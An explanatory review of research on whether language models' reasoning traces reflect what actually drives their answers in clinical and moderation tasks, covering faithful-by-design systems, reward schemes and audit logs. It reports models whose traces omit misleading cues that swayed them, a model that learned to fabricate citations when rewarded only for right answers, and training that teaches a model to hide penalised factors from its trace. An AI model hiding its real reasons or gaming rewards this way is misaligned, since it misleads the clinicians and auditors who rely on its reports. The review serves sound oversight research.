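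The study doesn't include the runs needed to distinguish these explanations from shortcuts. One run could delete all the concepts the model cited, and a comparison run could delete a similar amount of text it hadn't cited. If the model's answer stayed the same after all the cited concepts were deleted, the evidence for a shortcut would be much stronger.

The study also found that pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This low overlap is less alarming than it looks, because when a single model was asked the same question ten times, its answers shared only about 3% to 14% of their concepts from one run to the next. The comparison probably treats different wordings of a concept as different concepts.

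### Edits that the trace ignores

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed facts instead of deleting them. They asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic". The new reasoning trace still discussed acute mountain sickness, and the model still answered acetazolamide.

The full audit covered 14 models and four sets of medical questions. The most important edits swapped a patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report") or reversed a word such as "mild". The researchers then checked whether the trace mentioned the new information and whether the answer changed. Their main measure, the Chain-Decoupling Rate, is the share of edits for which neither happened. The rate was 72.9% over 10,615 edited questions, counting only the 11 open models because the researchers had not stored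 the traces of the three commercial ones.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A trace may also be faithful if it omits a fact that didn't affect the answer, such as a change in a patient's age from 40 to 75 when the model's choice of drug doesn't depend on age. The 72.9% includes both harmless cases like this and cases like the mountain sickness question, where the trace describes a different question from the one asked.

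The bottom right cell is more worrying, although the paper discusses it less. Edits changed the answer in 19.5% of cases, and in about 85% of those (16.6 ÷ 19.5) the trace did not mention the edit, so a reader could not have learned from it that the edit mattered. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

Xu and colleagues ran two further tests. Damaging the trace left accuracy almost unchanged, with a median difference of about zero. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help either, and the median open model was 0.4 percentage points more accurate when it answered directly. Both results fit the view that these questions don't need written steps. But the damage was sometimes trivial, since one edit changed a random number in the trace, which could be a step label. Overall accuracy can also stay level while individual answers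 change in both directions.

The researchers call a trace decorative if it doesn't drive the answer, and unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did. A decorative trace could still help a doctor check the answer. Most of the models tested were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest commercial one was GPT-4o, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

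### Traces that do affect the answer

Damaging a reasoning trace is a weak test if the damage misses the point on which the answer depends. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) edited that point. They gave two small models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. If a model had written that the heart looked enlarged, for example, the edited sentence might say that it looked normal. The researchers replaced the model's own reasoning with the edited sentence and let the model finish.

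The answer followed the edit in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, so these models were responding to the content. Presenting the same edited text as outside evidence lowered the rates to 33.3% and 55.9%. A test that shows a model its own reasoning as if it were someone else's can therefore badly understate how much the model relies on it.

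The models tracked some details much better than others. Edits to whether something was present carried through in 86.0% and 74.3% of cases, but edits that swapped left and right did so in only 17.2% and 47.4%. There were only 29 and 38 left–right edits, but surgeons must get this detail right.

LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged fewer than 11 words. A sentence saying that the heart is enlarged nearly answers the question "Is the heart enlarged?", so the model's answer would naturally follow from it. The experiment also doesn't show what led the model to write that sentence. It might have been the scan or just the wording of the question.

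Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, studied both how misleading context influences models and whether the models disclose that influence. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, which either gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or asserted without evidence that the option was right. The bare assertion misled all three models more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after invented evidence. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. The admitting doctor's note in the pneumonia case is closer to an authority's assertion.

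On a subset of 1,153 questions, 81% to 98% of the two open models' traces mentioned the misleading sentence. All three models' final responses mentioned it much less often, and GPT-5.4's final responses mentioned the bare assertion only 13% of the time. Customers cannot see GPT-5.4's raw trace, so a hospital using the model would miss most of these influences even if the trace recorded them.

To test whether traces could pass on an influence without mentioning it, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces from a small open model that ended at the planted answer but never mentioned the planted sentence. They attached the beginning of each trace to a copy of the question without that sentence and let the model finish it 30 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more likely the planted answer became. Its chance reached 50% with about a third of the trace kept for invented evidence, and with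 about 70% kept for assertions. The traces were passing on an influence they never mentioned, much as some did in Zaman and Srivastava's tests with a professor's hint. The researchers had no comparison with undisturbed traces, so the later rise for assertions may partly reflect how traces ordinarily approach their conclusions near the end.

Such traces can still help reviewers detect misled answers. A second model that read the traces of gpt-oss-120b caught 78% of the misled answers and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. When it read only the final responses, it caught no more than 32% of any model's misled answers. The researchers wrote the second model's instructions after studying the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

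### Does the cited rule decide a moderation case?

The reason a moderation model gives for its decision is usually a rule, and researchers can test that reason by changing the rule, the post or the person it attacks. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), the clearest experiment of this kind, changes the target. It took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, and filled each with seven different groups in turn. Four language models then classified the sentences and gave their reasons.

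All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but two missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. The reasons these models gave also varied with the group. One model described "I really can't stand women like you" as an expression of personal dislike, but treated the same sentence about other groups as an attack on a protected group. For Hy4 Preview, 22 of the 30 missed templates showed this contrast.

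The explanation about personal dislike is plausible enough that a reviewer who saw it alone might well accept it. Only the comparison shows that the model was not applying it as a rule. The explanation may still describe how the model interpreted the sentence, but it leaves out that this interpretation depended on the target being women.

The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The gap for women remained, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition does not mention immigrants, and with it in the prompt, one model missed more of the hateful sentences about them. The policy text therefore affected the verdicts in ways its author would not have wanted. A platform that adds a group to its written policy can't assume that the model will protect that group, even if the model's explanations cite the new wording.

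In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. They first gave the models short definitions of each category, then added the principles behind the policy, detailed rules, or both. Between 95% and 96% of the verdicts stayed the same after the additions.

A change in 4% or 5% of verdicts can greatly change the list of posts that a platform removes, because human reviewers considered only 27 posts harmful in a random sample of 1,000. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged in that sample and brought the verdicts closer to the human ones, so the rules affected borderline cases. For most posts, however, the model would have reached the same verdict without seeing the detailed rule that it might cite.

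Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to justify their verdicts on one set of posts by quoting the parts of the policy that supported them. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each left about half of the 177 rules unquoted. They tended to quote similar rules when they gave the same verdict on a post and different rules when their verdicts differed. The quotations therefore fit the verdicts, but they would also fit if each model reached its verdict first and selected a suitable rule afterwards. Llama Guard, which its developer had trained specially for safety classification, performed worse than the general model it was based on, even when it was given the full policy. If a policy barely influences a model's verdicts, an explanation from that model that quoted the policy would be hard to believe.

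Training can make models' explanations worse. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that learned to write well-organised reasons for the expected label, even when those reasons had no basis in the policy in the prompt. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that minor changes of wording can also alter verdicts on identical posts, which is a reason to repeat any test with several versions of the same rule.

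There is little evidence on moderation. In none of these experiments did researchers delete the rule that a model cited, or the passage it objected to, and check whether the verdict changed. For the woman's comment, the platform could run that test in an afternoon. It could remove rule H2.f, add an explicit exception for quotations, replace the ethnic minority with another group, and put the word "rats" outside the quotation marks, running each version many times. If the model still removed the comment under a policy that expressly allowed it, rule H2.f was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

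### From exam questions to patients' records

*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites research in which models' success on exam questions only weakly predicted their success on real cases, and the ranking of models could reverse. An exam question has one right answer, a short list of options and a tidy paragraph of mostly relevant facts, while a patient's record may run to hundreds of pages and include old diagnoses that later tests ruled out. If accuracy transfers so poorly from exams to real cases, there is little reason to expect a faithfulness score to transfer well.

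Models may also have seen published exam questions during training. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39%. They attribute the drop to a reliance on the position of the options, but memorised answers could have the same effect. A model that remembers the correct letter can answer without using its reasoning trace, so the trace would seem to have no effect on the answer. That explanation doesn't apply to a new patient, because the model has no memorised answer for that case.

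Tests with free-text answers are rarer. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) examined a model that diagnosed problems in mothers and children but often ran out of space before finishing its reasoning. In 75 of 94 unfinished cases, the reasoning trace already contained a diagnosis. When the researchers had the model complete its answer, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of those 75 cases. The trace predicted the model's answer well, but it did not necessarily show why the model gave that answer.

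*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) comes much closer to a decision that a patient might want to contest. It describes tests of language models that match patients to clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers altered the record so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied, then ran it again. The best of the ordinary language-model systems reversed its decision in only 65.0% of cases, and another did so in 48.9%. The researchers addressed the stated reasons together, so redundancy among them can't explain the remaining rejections. Either the first explanation left out a reason, or the model produced a new one after the record changed. Another model checked the altered records and may have missed some faulty ones, but a patient who relied on these explanations would often still have been rejected.

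Individual medical explanations fail in the same way. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Claude's answer to a MedQA question depended most on the patient's living conditions and medical history, which its explanations often omitted. The explanations always mentioned the physical examination, which had hardly any effect on the answer.

Exam-style tests therefore show that these failures happen, sometimes in capable commercial models, but not how often they happen on a hospital ward. The rate there could be lower, because a complicated case may force the model to work through its reasoning in writing. It could also be higher, because real records are full of colleagues' opinions, and models are most likely to follow, and least likely to disclose, an unsupported opinion from an authority. To find out its own rate, a hospital would have to test its system on its own records, starting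 with notes in which one doctor has suggested an answer to the next.

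## How can a system be built so that its recorded steps produce the answer?

A system's recorded steps are guaranteed to produce its answer only if the part that gives the answer receives those steps and nothing else. Several designs achieve this, and they work best when the problem can be solved by a calculation or a list of rules. In each design, though, another part must first read the patient's notes or the user's post, and the guarantee does not cover that reading. Training can also make a language model's written reasoning more reliable, but it cannot guarantee that the reasoning produces the answer.

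### A model reads the notes and a program decides

Suppose a hospital reduces the dose of a drug for patients whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. The dosing rule is invented, but doctors really do estimate clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

A language model reads the medical notes of an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. It passes these facts to an ordinary program, which calculates the answer.

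| Step | Done by | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notes | Language model | Female, 80, 60 kg, creatinine 1.5 |
| Calculate clearance | Program | 28.3 mL/min |
| Compare with 30 | Program | Below |
| Choose the dose | Program | Reduced |

If someone changes the recorded creatinine to 1.4 and reruns the program, the clearance becomes 30.4 and the patient gets the usual dose. The program must use the edited value because it has no other source for the number. Some edits do not change the dose (a creatinine of 1.6 gives a clearance of 26.6, which is still below 30), but anyone can work out from the formula that the dose changes at a creatinine of just under 1.42.

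Errors can still enter when the model reads the notes. Suppose the patient's creatinine was 1.4 on Monday and 1.5 on Wednesday, and the admitting doctor wrote that the usual dose should be fine. If the model picks Monday's result, perhaps because of that remark, the program will calculate a clearance of 30.4 and recommend the usual dose. The record will show the calculation accurately but won't mention the remark. An out-of-date weight of 66 kg would also lead the program to recommend the usual dose, since it gives a clearance of 31.2 even with the right creatinine. The hospital could reduce this risk by having the program fetch the latest result from the laboratory database, and by storing where in the notes the model found each remaining fact.

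Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) developed a general version of this design in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model translates a question into a mixture of English comments and code, and a conventional interpreter runs the code to get the answer. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 63.3% with ordinary written reasoning to 72.3%. When the researchers removed the interpreter and had Codex predict the answer, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points, so Codex could not reliably replace the interpreter.

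The method did worse on general-knowledge questions that need several steps, scoring 63.0% against 72.5%. Codex often made syntax errors in the logic language used for these questions, and looking up facts was often harder than combining them.

Only the code produces the answer, and nothing ensures that the English comments match it. Deleting the comments made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets where the researchers tried it. A doctor who reads only the comments may therefore get a plausible explanation that isn't faithful to the code.

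The code can also contain false facts. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning included the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. *Logic-LM* (2023), which passes translated problems to logic solvers, describes its reasoning as faithful if the translation is correct. It might be more accurate to say that the reasoning is still faithful after a mistranslation, but solves the wrong problem.

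### Clinical rules that declare their evidence

People can also write the rules in advance, so that no model has to produce code for each case. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule language for finding genetic variants that might cause disease. The program tests each variant against a list of rules in order and selects or rejects it according to the first rule that matches. For one family, a list of 21 steps reduced about 5.6 million variants to 55.

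In a shortened version of the list, the record for one selected variant shows that the variant did not match the first thirteen rules but matched the fourteenth. This settles what to conclude when either of two reasons would have been enough, which deletion tests on language models could not do. The record identifies the rule that decided the case, and an auditor can run the remaining rules to see whether any would have given the same result.

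Each rule also carries labels, which the researchers call meta-predicates, for the kind of evidence it should use. The labels cover its purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and method. Before the rules run, a checker compares the labels with a dictionary of more than 100 variables. For example, an AI system might propose replacing a rule based on clinical evidence with one based on a computer prediction, because that improves accuracy on the training data. The checker rejects the change if the rule is still labelled as clinical evidence.

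The checker does not assess whether a rule is medically sound. It would pass a dosing rule with a threshold of 40 instead of 30, because both versions use the same kind of evidence. A rule also passes if at least one of its variables matches each label, so somebody could add an unsuitable variable next to a suitable one without triggering an error. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this loose test to avoid too many false alarms. They call the system a proof of concept, and it handles only yes-or-no decisions. Nobody has yet tested whether the labels reduce mistakes in practice.

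### Steps that cannot see the question

Some problems are hard to turn into code but can still be divided into small inferences. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, use a language model for every step but restrict what it sees. The system starts with a question and a list of statements that contains everything needed to answer it. It then repeats two operations:

1. The selection step reads the question and the list, and picks a few statements.
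2. The inference step reads only those statements, draws a conclusion and adds it to the list.

The system's answer is the last conclusion it draws. In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The system selects the statements that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and infers that lions are often white. It then combines this with the statement that Greg is a lion and concludes that Greg is white. If the list of statements also included a green lion, a reader could see from the recorded steps which lion the system had relied on.

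On ten sets of logic problems, a model with seven billion parameters averaged 58.75% with this method and 41.32% with ordinary written reasoning. A model forty times larger averaged 44.03% with ordinary written reasoning. The method requires at least two runs of the model for every step.

In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) call a trace valid if it meets two conditions: every statement a step uses comes from the original list or an earlier conclusion, and every conclusion follows logically from the statements selected. Their system enforces the first condition by making the selection model choose statements by number, so it cannot invent any. The second condition depends on the inference model, which can still reason badly. The system can also answer "Unknown", which is useful in medicine. On one set of logic puzzles, it was nearly always right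 when it gave any other answer.

The weak point is the selection step, because it receives the question and every statement. In the case of the man with pneumonia, the admitting doctor's suggestion could lead it to select only the facts that support the antibiotic the doctor suggested. Each inference would follow from those facts, but the record would omit the suggestion that had guided their selection.

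### Deciding from named concepts

Images do not come as a list of statements. For these, developers can use a concept bottleneck, which first estimates a fixed set of named features and then decides from the estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g estimates the concepts and f turns them into the answer, ŷ. Their main example grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that concept, and the model recalculates the grade.

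The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the typical error was 0.418 on a four-level scale, compared with 0.441 for a standard model. On photographs of 200 bird species, the error rate rose from 17.5% to 19.9% when the researchers trained the two parts together, and to 24.0% when they trained them separately.

Training the parts together is more accurate on the birds, but it can make the record less trustworthy. The model's estimate for "bone spur" is a number, and joint training might teach the model to use small differences in that number to pass on other information about the image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this problem, called concept leakage, and explains that it undermines both the meaning of the concepts and the effect of correcting them. The answer still depends only on the recorded numbers, but they no longer mean what their labels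 suggest, so a reader would misunderstand them.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tested for a related failure, in which a model bypasses its concepts, by entering correct and incorrect concept values. Such a model should respond less to either. The list of concepts may also omit one that the model needs. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) examined this problem with an artificial task about robots and found that correcting the concepts usually improved accuracy, but could reduce it when software had generated the list.

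A platform could use the same idea for the woman's comment. A language model would answer whether the comment compares a protected group with animals, whether it quotes someone, and whether the author condemns the remark. A short rule would then use those three answers to reach a verdict. If the model wrongly labeled the quotation as her own opinion, she could point to that answer, and correcting it would change the verdict.

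### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models whose whole calculation people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a simple scoring system, instead of building an opaque model and then explaining it. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary. If explanations match it only 90% of the time, a reader can't tell whether theirs is among the 10% that are wrong.

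Rudin also denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. Her best example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was about as accurate. Using fewer inputs also reduces data errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if each has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

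Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data with meaningful variables, and even there it does not always hold. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared an opaque model with an interpretable one that adds up a separate curve for each variable. Given one case with the outcome and one without, the opaque model ranked them correctly 91.7% of the time and the interpretable model 90.0%. The paper concludes that an accurate opaque model with good explanations gives up little. This doesn't address Rudin's point about the person who receives a wrong explanation, though it may be true on average.

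There is also a moral argument for the more accurate model. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes the view that medical AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, so some opacity is acceptable. *“Just” accuracy?* summarizes the philosopher Alex London's version of this argument, in which he notes that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. If an interpretable model misses more cancers, choosing it for its explanations harms patients.

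*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes one reply, that accuracy alone does not ensure better health, because people respond differently to a machine's output than to their own judgement. This is a good reason to measure patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the interpretable model would do better. The choice should probably depend on the size of the accuracy gap and the harm from each kind of error. Rudin's argument is stronger for recruitment, where accuracy is hard to define and applicants have a right to contest the result.

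It also covers less of the process there than it seems to. The logistics company could calculate its scores from a table of qualifications and years of experience, and publish the formula. But something has to turn 300 CVs into that table. If a language model does this and marks down an applicant's experience because of his career gap, the gap will lower his score even though the formula is readable.

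### Rewarding individual steps

All these designs limit what the final decision can depend on. When a task needs a general language model, developers can instead try to train it to reason better in writing. If they reward only the right answer, they also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach it. Suppose a model calculating the 80-year-old woman's clearance omits the multiplication by 0.85 and also misreads her creatinine as 1.7. It gets a clearance of 29.4 and still correctly reduces the dose. Process supervision, which scores each step, would penalise both mistakes.

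Creswell and Shanahan trained a language model to score reasoning traces for logic problems. They trained it on correct partial traces and on copies in which they had replaced one supporting statement with a random one. Their system used the scores to choose between possible next steps, but a developer could use the same kind of score as a reward. In the training examples, a step was correct only if it was logically valid and lay on the shortest known route to the answer, so the model may give a low score to a sound but roundabout argument.

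Process supervision encourages valid steps, but not necessarily the steps the model used to reach its answer. A model that copies the admitting doctor's suggestion and then writes a valid argument for it would get full marks.

Training on interventions addresses this more directly. The developer edits a step and rewards the model if its answer follows the edit. For example, the model should reduce the dose after a trace that gives a clearance of 28.3, but not after the same trace with 38.3. Enough pairs like this should make the answer depend on the written number. But they could also teach the model to follow its own mistakes that it would otherwise have noticed and corrected. The training also can't ensure that the trace is complete, because an unmentioned suggestion could still have influenced the steps before the edited one.

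### Rewards for supported claims

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its cited evidence less reliable. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, write a summary of the evidence with citations, and answer a question. After initial training on good examples, 16.5% of the claims in its summaries were fabricated, meaning that they had no citation or that the cited source did not support them. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6% but also raised fabrication to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards.

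The researchers then changed the reward:

reward = accuracy × gate + 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × searches

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Relevance is the share of searches that found something relevant, and the last term is the share of the search allowance that the model used. A separate program estimates how well each claim's citations support it, from 0 to 1. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support term is their average and the gate is 1. Otherwise, the support term is −0.5 and the gate is 0, so the model gets no credit for a right answer.

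Suppose the model uses 40% of its allowance, all its searches are relevant, and its supported claims average 0.9. The gate then changes which mistakes pay best:

| Answer | Claims | Reward with the gate | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All supported | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Wrong | All supported | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Right | One unsupported | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Wrong | One unsupported | −0.09 | −0.09 |

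With the gate, a wrong answer with honest citations receives a higher reward than a right answer with an unsupported claim; without it, the right answer receives more. In the experiment, the fabrication rate was 4.7% with the full method, 12.8% without the gate and 28.5% without any reward for support. Accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.1%.

A supported claim may still have played no part in the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces agreement with the evidence but doesn't guarantee that the evidence influenced the decision. When they replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, the full system's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 for the version trained only on right answers. This is indirect evidence that the full system relied more on what it had retrieved, at least on average. The researchers tested models with 7 and 14 billion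 parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on the largest models.

### Rewarding traces for looking good

Rewarding a model for how its trace looks can make the trace less informative. Suppose the maker of the recruitment software penalises its model whenever a trace mentions a career gap. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring career gaps or by leaving them out of the trace. It will tend to learn to leave them out if training still rewards it for rejecting people with gaps because past recruiters rejected them. The traces will then look fairer, but they will no longer show the maker that the model counts career gaps against applicants.

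Broad quality scores carry a similar risk. Chen and colleagues also rated their systems for correctness, relevance, consistency, factual support and overclaiming. Training on right answers alone raised the average from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 but lowered factual support from 3.25 to 2.82. A developer who used the average as a reward would have encouraged this training even though it made the citations worse.

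Peng and colleagues, whose model depended more on a known answer when told to hide it, also found that other models trained on the resulting traces performed worse. Results were up to ten percentage points better when the model was instead told to start with an outline of its reasoning, with labels such as "planning" and "inference" and no specific values.

Developers can limit the damage by not scoring the style or tone of the raw trace and by rewarding a separate summary for clarity. MedAgent-R1 partly does this, since its support score applies to the evidence summary and not to the reasoning before it. A reward for supported claims is also harder to earn with text that only looks well supported, because a program checks the text against a source. But that program can make mistakes, and a model under enough training pressure may learn to exploit them.

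### Choosing between the designs

The accuracy figures show how much each design gained or lost compared with an alternative on the same task. They can't be used to rank the designs, because they come from different tasks and from models of different ages.

| Design | Accuracy | Main cost | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model translates and a program decides | Better than written reasoning on school maths, worse on general knowledge | Tools and translation for each kind of problem | Everything after the translation |
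| Labelled clinical rules | Depends on the rules | Experts to write the rules and classify the evidence | Every rule tested, but not how the data arose |
| Selection and inference | Better than written reasoning on logic problems | Two or more model runs per step | The facts selected and the conclusions, but not why the model selected those facts |
| Concept bottleneck | Slightly better on X-rays, worse on birds | People to label concepts in the training data | The path from concepts to answer, unless other information leaks in |
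| Interpretable model | Often close to an opaque model on structured data | Careful preparation of data, and sometimes slower training | The whole calculation, but not data entry |
| Rewards for supported claims | About the same as rewarding only right answers | Extra training, and about eight seconds per question | Which sources support each claim, but not what caused the answer |

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that slower training mainly affects methods that search for very compact models.

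For the dosing rule, there is little reason to use a language model for anything except reading the notes. The calculation is known and takes very little computing power, and a pharmacist can check it by hand. A treatment plan for a patient with several illnesses would be much harder to write as rules, so a hospital might use a program for the doses and a language model with cited evidence for the rest. The record should show which parts came from the program and which from the language model.

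For the woman's comment, the platform could apply a fixed rule to the model's answers to the three named questions and leave the forty-three reports out of the prompt. The reports could still determine which posts the model reviews, but they could not affect its answers about this comment. Nobody would need a trace to rule out that influence.

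## How is a reasoning trace captured and protected from change?

A hospital or platform can usually capture a model's full reasoning trace only if the model is open (anyone can download and run it). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw traces of their hosted models and return, at most, a readable summary and an encrypted copy. Cryptography can show whether anyone has changed the saved text, but not whether the text was true or complete when it was saved.

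### What the model companies return

| Model | Raw trace | Reasoning summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, hosted by OpenAI | No | On request | If OpenAI isn't storing the responses |
| Claude, hosted by Anthropic | No | On request for most recent models | Yes |
| Gemini, hosted by Google | No | On request | Yes |
| gpt-oss, on the customer's own machines | Yes | Only if the customer makes one | Not needed |

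According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini service returns only the final answer by default. Even when a customer turns summaries on, Google may return an empty one. Customers may be able to get the raw trace from gpt-oss without running the model themselves, because OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the model to return the trace unless the customer opts out.

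The companies give several reasons for hiding traces. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety when discussing its older o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI also restricts how customers can reuse encrypted reasoning, partly to prevent distillation (training one model to imitate another). Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati's point that raw traces are valuable training data for competitors.

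These are much stronger reasons for not giving every customer thousands of traces than for refusing to show a court the one trace behind a disputed decision. In a reply to *Massive Regression*, a thread on its developer forum, Google said raw reasoning could become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" because people will need to trace what the systems do.

Customers can't easily get around the restriction by asking a model to include its reasoning in its answer. Several recent Claude models may refuse, and if a model complied, the hospital would get an account written for a reader, which might differ from the trace.

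### What a summary may leave out

Suppose the antibiotic software runs on a hosted model. The hidden trace for the man with pneumonia might contain the sentence "The admitting doctor suggests this drug, and the guideline supports it". The summary might be "Compared the patient's history with the guideline and chose a drug". Both are accurate, but the second doctor would learn of the suggestion only from the trace.

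Linzmayer and Elhadad found that final responses disclosed a misleading sentence much less often than readable traces did. Reasoning summaries may omit such information too. They aren't final responses, but they are also shorter than the trace, and whoever shortens a trace has to decide what matters.

Even without the original trace, the hospital can add a colleague's suggestion to copies of old cases, find those where the suggestion changes the AI's answer, and count how many of the summaries mention it. This tests the trace and the summary together, so the hospital wouldn't know which of them had left out the suggestion. For most purposes it wouldn't need to know, because its doctors and auditors will see only the summary.

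### The fields of a step-level record

The hospital's software might save this entry when the model recommends the antibiotic:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and step | Case 3071, step 3, after step 2 |
| Time | 14:06:09 to 14:06:31 UTC |
| Model | The version requested and the version that answered |
| Prompt and settings | Prompt version 12, medium effort |
| Inputs | The exact text sent, including the admitting doctor's note |
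| Retrieved sources | Pneumonia guideline, third edition, section 4 |
| Reasoning text | "Compared the patient's history with the guideline and chose a drug" |
| Kind of reasoning text | Summary by the provider |
| Tool calls and results | Searched the guideline database, found two passages |
| Output | A drug from a different class |
| Human action | Doctor 12 opened the guideline at 14:08 and accepted at 14:09 |
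| Final decision | Prescribed at 14:10 |

The human action and the final decision come after the recommendation, so the software should write them as new entries that refer to step 3. That way it never has to reopen an earlier entry.

The record needs both model versions because the one a hospital tested may not be the one that answered. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that trade, points out that companies can update hosted models without notice.

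The input field should contain the text as the model received it, or a reference to a frozen copy. If the model ran on Wednesday and the laboratory corrects a blood result on Thursday, an investigator who follows a link to the live patient record will see a value that the model never received. Agents with a memory need another field for what they read from it. In a hypothetical example from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads a falsified headline on the first day, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys its shares on the third and fifth days. The inputs on the fifth day might look sound to someone who couldn't see the stored belief.

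Labelling the kind of reasoning text is useful because a blank field could mean several things. The model may have skipped its reasoning because the question was simple, or the software may never have requested a summary. Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety and returns only an encrypted block. OpenAI acknowledges in a developer forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that o3 sometimes left out a summary the customer had requested, particularly when the request included tools.

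The field can also contain text that isn't reasoning. Some recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. When summaries are on, the customer can't tell these updates from summaries of reasoning.

### Two proposed formats

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a model's whole life. It records who approved the training data, which version was in use, when somebody changed a prompt, and who waived a control and why. One scenario is a hospital where abnormal test results were followed up late, often after doctors used a language model to draft their notes. The log would show which version and prompt were active at each visit, but much less about any single note, because entries for individual outputs in the paper's trial software consist mainly of response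 times, fingerprints of the text and an optional short preview.

*Agentic process evidence*, an October 2026 proposal from the software vendor JFrog, is closer to a step-level record. It has one log per agent session, with the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and their results, and replies. A signed statement links the sessions to their outcome, such as a change to a program, and names the person responsible and any reviewers.

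The proposal has two weaknesses for disputed decisions. Its format has a place for the chain of thought but no required field to mark it as raw or summarised. The sample log names Claude Opus 4.8, whose raw reasoning customers never receive, so a real log from that model could contain at most a summary. The proposal also allows a company to leave out the session log of a customer support case if the log contains another company's product secrets. In the example, an agent refuses a refund in 17 seconds with no person involved. If the company left out that log, the customer's file could be a signed statement about a session that nobody outside the company can read.

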